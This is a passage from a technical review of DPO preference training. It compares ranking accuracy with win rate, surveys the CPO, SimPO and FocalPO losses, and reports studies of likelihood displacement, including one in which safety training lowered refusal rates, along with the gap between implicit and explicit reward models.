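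Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities, and its only parameter, θ, sets them in the proportions exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes A more probable and B less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that people prefer A to C and raises θ. At β = 10, the probabilities end up near 36.7 percent for A, 30.1 percent for B and 33.2 percent for C. The best response, B, is now the least likely, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ.

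The failure in this example comes from interference between comparisons, which depends on how often each one occurs in the data. Neither the threshold nor the shrinking gradient is responsible, because no pair starts out in the wrong order and the optimizer is perfect. How much of the failure on HH-RLHF comes from such interference is unknown.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each training response's implicit reward to account for what the model cannot express. They measured how often the trained model scored the chosen response above the rejected one, a test close to ranking accuracy. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 80 percent of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose by 67 percent of its starting value with AuxDPO and 56 percent with DPO. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the gains were 32 and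 14 percent. The DPO results suggest that the very small change on HH-RLHF may not carry over to every dataset, especially one with clearer differences between responses.

### Changing the loss

An early way around the problem was to drop the reference model. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues released in the same month as the 2024 ranking paper, does this and requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin in length-normalized log-probability. A wrongly ranked pair therefore has a high loss from the start of training. The drawback is that SimPO, unlike DPO, is not derived from the RLHF objective.

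In constrained preference optimization (CPO), Yang and colleagues keep the reference model and subtract an extra margin inside the loss, so that a pair must improve further before its weight shrinks. The margin is a constant γ times the sum of 1/p_ref for the two responses. This formula is hard to apply as written, because with their value of γ = 0.25, the running pair would have a margin of about 3 × 10^25 and its weight would stay at 1 indefinitely. They presumably used a rescaled version in their experiments.

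In their most relevant experiment, they deliberately damaged the reference models by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent for CPO. This supports the view that a poor reference model hurts DPO, but it does not establish that corrected rankings produced CPO's higher win rates. In another test, which did not include ordinary DPO, they removed the handicap directly by setting c to zero for every wrongly ranked pair. That version scored 23.9 percent against CPO's 34.0, so CPO's advantage must come partly from something other than removing the handicap.

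*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and gives difficult pairs less weight. It multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p is σ(margin) and γ is 0.05. For a pair with a margin of -3, like the VPN example, this lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.69. A version that instead emphasized pairs with negative margins did worse than DPO.

Both papers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same dataset and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

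| Method | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 25.1% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 25.9% |
| FocalPO | 54.7% | Not tested |
| CPO | Not tested | 26.6% |

FocalPO beats DPO by 6.5 points, but the two DPO results differ by 23 points. Differences in tuning and evaluation evidently matter more than the choice of loss, and the small gaps within each column are weak evidence for any explanation.

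FocalPO also rests on a misreading of the 2024 finding. Chen and colleagues measured the order of the probabilities, but Liu and colleagues describe the finding as a failure to correct rankings that the implicit reward model got wrong before training. There are no such rankings, because every response has an implicit reward of zero before training. This makes p one half for every pair at the start, so FocalPO initially treats pairs the same whether or not the reference model ranks them correctly. It then reduces the weight of pairs whose implicit rewards have moved in the wrong direction during training. This may be useful when labels are unreliable, but it does not single out the pairs with a large c.

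It is also not settled whether pairs with low margins should get less weight in training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) computed margins with an already aligned model and kept only the tenth of the pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones. Training on this subset beat training on all the data in more than 67 percent of their comparisons. FocalPO instead computes margins with the model being trained, so the two results can both be right.

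## Does low ranking accuracy matter for alignment?

A model can write better responses after preference training even if it still ranks most of the same pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

In the first test, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and saved checkpoints up to the point of lowest validation loss. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4 compare 500 responses to training prompts with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate both improved while the weights were still close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline in win rate.

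The second test varied the strength of the reference model. The researchers multiplied the reference log-ratio c by a new setting, γ:

loss = −log σ( β × (L + γ × c) )

Here L is again the trained model's log-ratio. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference model from the loss. For the running pair, with c = 20 and β = 0.1, the setting has these effects:

| γ | Loss at the start | Weight at the start | Loss at which the order becomes correct |
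|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

A small γ concentrates training on pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. At γ = 2, a wrongly ranked pair starts with a low loss, and training concentrates on pairs already in the right order.

Chen and colleagues trained nine models, with γ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Among the models with γ of at least 1.25, higher ranking accuracy went with a higher win rate. Among the models whose weights had moved furthest, it went with a lower win rate.

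The researchers speculate that increasing the reward margin too much damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. They did not test this directly, for example by measuring fluency or knowledge at each checkpoint. The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and one automatic judge, and with 500 comparisons the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. SimPO also drops the reference model, yet it had a higher win rate than DPO in both comparisons described earlier, so the decline may depend on the rest of the training setup.

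### Why win rate can rise while rankings stay wrong

Zhang and Ranganath base their case against ranking accuracy on their proof, published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, that only a form of win rate meets two conditions. Both conditions concern a score that compares a model with a fixed competitor, called the anchor.

The first condition is preference consistency. If there is only one prompt, and the model and the anchor each give one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. The second is prevalence consistency. If a model behaves like model 1 in 70 percent of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors.

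Only one formula satisfies both:

score = average of h( P(people prefer the model's response to the anchor's) )

The average is over prompts and the responses that the model and the anchor generate, and h can be any strictly increasing function. When h(z) = z, the score is the ordinary win rate. The formula follows because any model is a mixture of models that each give one fixed response. The first condition determines the score of each of these models, and the second determines how to combine those scores.

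Ranking accuracy violates the second condition because it counts every pair equally. In the running pair, the trained model's probability of writing the more probable response is only about 3 × 10^-20. Swapping the two probabilities would make the ranking correct but change the win rate on that prompt by less than 10^-19.

Supervised fine-tuning shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a model generates two responses to each prompt, people choose the better one, and developers train the model to imitate the chosen responses. Zhang and Ranganath show that perfect training would multiply each response's probability by a factor proportional to its average chance of beating another of the model's responses. The win rate over the original model would then be

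0.5 + 2 × the variance of that average chance

If people always agree on which response is better, and the model rarely repeats itself, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67 percent. But the probability of a response that beats three quarters of the alternatives, relative to one that beats a quarter of them, only triples. That adds 1.1 to the log-ratio, which would move the example pair from -20 to -18.9. The model would write noticeably better responses but still make almost all of the same large ranking errors. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on preferred responses barely raises ranking accuracy.

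The theorem is a limited guide to safety. A suitable h can penalize a bad response heavily, but the penalty must be proportional to how often the response appears, so the score cannot express a strict upper limit on how often a model may cause harm. Win rate also depends on the judges, so a high win rate will not reveal false or harmful responses that they cannot recognize.

Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Training on fixed pairs can improve the model's ranking within each pair while moving probability to a poor response that is not in the data. Zhang and Ranganath offer this as an explanation for the mismatch Chen and colleagues observed between loss and win rate. Generating fresh pairs throughout training removes this cause, but a lower loss still does not guarantee a higher win rate. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit reward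 predicts people's choices, and the prediction can improve without the responses getting better.

RLHF does aim at a form of win rate, but it can still fail, apparently because it is hard to optimize. When Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF prompts, RLHF reached win rates of 55 to 70 percent over the starting model, depending on β. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge they used for the final evaluation should have helped, but win rates fell to between 42 and 55 percent. Across all the variants they tried, training loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective did, which suggests that optimization was the main obstacle.

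### When the chosen response becomes less likely

A model can become less safe when training moves probability to responses outside the data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen responses become less probable on average even though the preference loss falls. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words, but the researchers call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

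They first showed this with single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
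| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The opposite answer gained probability when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. At each step, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and this subtraction cancels much of what the two vectors have in common.

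Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

For longer responses, the researchers used the model's hidden states to derive a similarity score called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). They trained models on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher CHES scores, and it rose in groups with low scores.

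Their safety experiment used DPO with the sole aim of making Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe prompts. Both models, already trained to follow instructions, generated two responses to each prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred. In more than 70 percent of cases both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO instead reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

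Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the decline but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues note that many developers have used DPO successfully, and they do not claim the problem occurs everywhere.

This failure differs from low ranking accuracy because, in these experiments, the chosen response often remained more probable than the rejected one. A model could therefore rank two refusals correctly while becoming more likely to comply with the request, which ranking accuracy would not measure. The two problems also tend to affect different pairs. High CHES scores often occur when the rejected response is longer, whereas the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues print have much longer chosen responses.

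### Judging unseen responses

A DPO model can also serve as a reward model, in which case the relevant measure is reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy. On unseen pairs, its implicit rewards are often less accurate than those of an explicit reward model.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same training data and loss for both. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response, while the implicit model uses token probabilities.

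| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
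| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models' advantage is largest when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit models' reliance on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that could take its place, including synonyms. In a controlled test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the original responses. When the researchers paraphrased the responses and used new prompts, the explicit models stayed at 100 percent and the implicit ones fell to 1.9 percent, far worse than guessing.

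They also tested whether implicit models do worse because these models must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3 percent of test pairs but could not generate any correct routes.

Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not explain the gap either. Without the reference model, reward accuracy equals ranking accuracy. Some of the low ranking accuracy on unseen pairs may therefore come from this reliance on wording, as well as from the reference log-ratio.

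*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found a similar difference on a benchmark of 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses in different styles and several prompts that each call for one of those styles. A reward model from the Tulu 3 family chose the better-suited response in 62.7 percent of pairs, compared with 55.4 percent for the implicit reward of a DPO model with the same underlying language model. When picking the best of four responses, the reward model was right 39.3 percent of the time and the implicit reward 31.1 percent, where chance is 25 percent. Zhou and Li compared released models instead of training matched versions, so this is weaker evidence about the cause of the difference.

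### Could poor rankings cause feedback loops?

Chen and colleagues warn that low ranking accuracy could cause "strong negative feedback loops" when language models judge other models' responses or help to improve themselves. They did not test this. A model acting as a judge usually reads the responses and gives a verdict, without comparing how likely it would be to write each one. It may be unlikely to write a long technical answer but still recognize that it is better than a short one.

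Zhou and Li scored the same responses with one model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, in four ways:

| How the model judged | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the response, with earlier tokens weighted more | 61.3% |
| Probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a response is good | 66.8% |
| Ranking all four responses at once | 58.2% |
| Giving each response a score from 1 to 10 | 43.8% |

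The first method is close to ranking accuracy, but it weights each token 7 percent less than the one before, so the first 50 tokens carry about 97 percent of the total weight. The last result is below chance, probably because the benchmark counts ties as errors. Accuracy varies by 23 percentage points with the method alone, so measuring a model's ranking accuracy can't reliably replace testing its verdicts.

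A feedback loop is more plausible if developers use a model's response probabilities or implicit rewards to label new training pairs, because ranking errors would then enter the next round of data. To test for a loop, researchers would need to train the model for several rounds and check it against human labels after each one. A model that labels pairs by stating which response is better could also reinforce its own mistakes, but ranking accuracy does not measure those mistakes.

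### Stronger reference models and fresh data

Chen and colleagues see their results as a reason to use stronger reference models and to update both the reference model and the training pairs during training. A reference model that ranked more pairs correctly would leave fewer for DPO to reverse. It is less clear how to get one, since fine-tuning on preferred responses barely improves ranking and GPT-2 ranks HH-RLHF pairs about as well as models many times its size.

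Updating the reference model has a clearer effect on the gradient. In the running pair, a single DPO run must reach a margin of 2 to correct the order. If developers make the current model the new reference when the margin reaches 1, the margin returns to zero and the pair's weight returns to one half. Two such rounds require 5.4 units of training instead of 8.4, by the earlier formula m + exp(m) − 1. For a pair with c = 50, five rounds require 13.6 units instead of 152. However, each update weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the original. If every round reached its optimum on the same preferences, n rounds would give the same result as one run with β divided by n.

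Fresh on-policy pairs make training more relevant to what the model will write, but they do not ensure small reference log-ratios, as Yang and colleagues' measurements on model-generated responses showed. They also do not prevent likelihood displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models had generated their own training pairs. It occurred because the two responses in a pair were often too similar, and filtering worked only when Razin and colleagues kept no more than about 15 percent of the pairs.

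Zhang and Ranganath recommend comparing checkpoints by win rate instead of DPO loss when deciding when to stop training. Chen and colleagues suggest that ranking accuracy could still be useful alongside win rate, because the point where the two begin to diverge may indicate when to add new on-policy pairs.
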